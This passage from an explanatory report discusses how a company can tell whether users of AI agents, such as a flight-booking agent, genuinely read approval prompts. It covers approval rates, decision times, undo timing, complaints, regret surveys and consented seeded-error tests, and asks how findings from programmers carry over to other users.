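Approval rates are most useful when the company compares types of action. In Yan's experiment, most people who reviewed every action allowed the call to the airport, but only 7 of the 34 allowed the public post about the trip. People who make such distinctions are probably reading the requests. If users of the flight-booking agent approved tickets, insurance and credit cards at the same 97%, the company should worry that they aren't reading them.

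The company can use decision times to find answers that were too fast to be informed, such as a one-second response to a 30-word notice. But slower decisions aren't always better. In the approval study, people decided faster with the stated consequence than with the log, without approving more unsafe requests.

The timing of undos matters as well as their number. A user who cancels the insurance an hour after the purchase has probably read the notice, while one who cancels a year later, on the day of the renewal charge, probably missed it. A rise in late cancellations therefore suggests that more users are missing the notice, even if the total number of cancellations stays the same.

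Complaints are more useful for explaining failures than for counting them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, for example, some users who reported file damage had switched the prompts off and others couldn't interpret them, and these two problems need different fixes. But a count of complaints leaves out failures that users haven't noticed, and Matt Robb noticed a problem only when a stranger turned up at his house.

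Follow-up questions give the closest estimate of the two error rates, if the company asks about refusals as well as approvals. A few days after the decision, it could ask a random sample of users, "Your agent bought travel insurance with your flight. Did you want it?" It could ask others, "You stopped your agent from buying a checked bag. Did you need one after all?" The share who regret an approval roughly corresponds to wrong actions let through, and the share who regret a refusal to right actions stopped. Some people will defend whatever they chose, so the true rates may be higher.

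A company could also run seeded-error tests in the live product with users who have agreed to them. For example, the agent could ask for approval to buy a seat upgrade that the user never requested. If the user approved it, the software would immediately explain the test and would not buy the upgrade. Such tests would have to be rare because every fake prompt uses up attention and some trust.

### From programmers to other users

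Much of this evidence comes from programmers, who differ from other users in ways that have opposite effects. They know more about what can go wrong, which helps them catch it. In the eye-tracking study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the difficulties they found to be worse for people who understand agents less accurately. Programmers also have automatic tests and saved versions of their files, while someone booking a flight usually has neither.

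On the other hand, a hidden fault in code is harder to find than a line that reads "Travel insurance: $25". Programmers may also answer hundreds of prompts in a session, while a person who books three flights a year has far fewer chances to get used to them. The 39% detection rate therefore can't serve as an estimate for a shopping or travel agent, where the rate could be higher or lower.

The gap between feeling careful and catching errors seems more likely to carry over. It also appeared when tech workers checked answers to everyday questions such as ticket prices. Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, felt in control even with the permission system that protected them least. In interviews for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), users of browser agents said they watched closely, took over in risky situations and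 required confirmation for sensitive tasks. These accounts describe perceived and behavioural oversight, and the programmers who missed silent defects could have given similar ones.

None of the experiments put participants' own money or data at risk. People might check more carefully when they could lose something, or less carefully when no researcher is watching. A developer of a consumer agent can find out only by planting errors in its own users' tasks.
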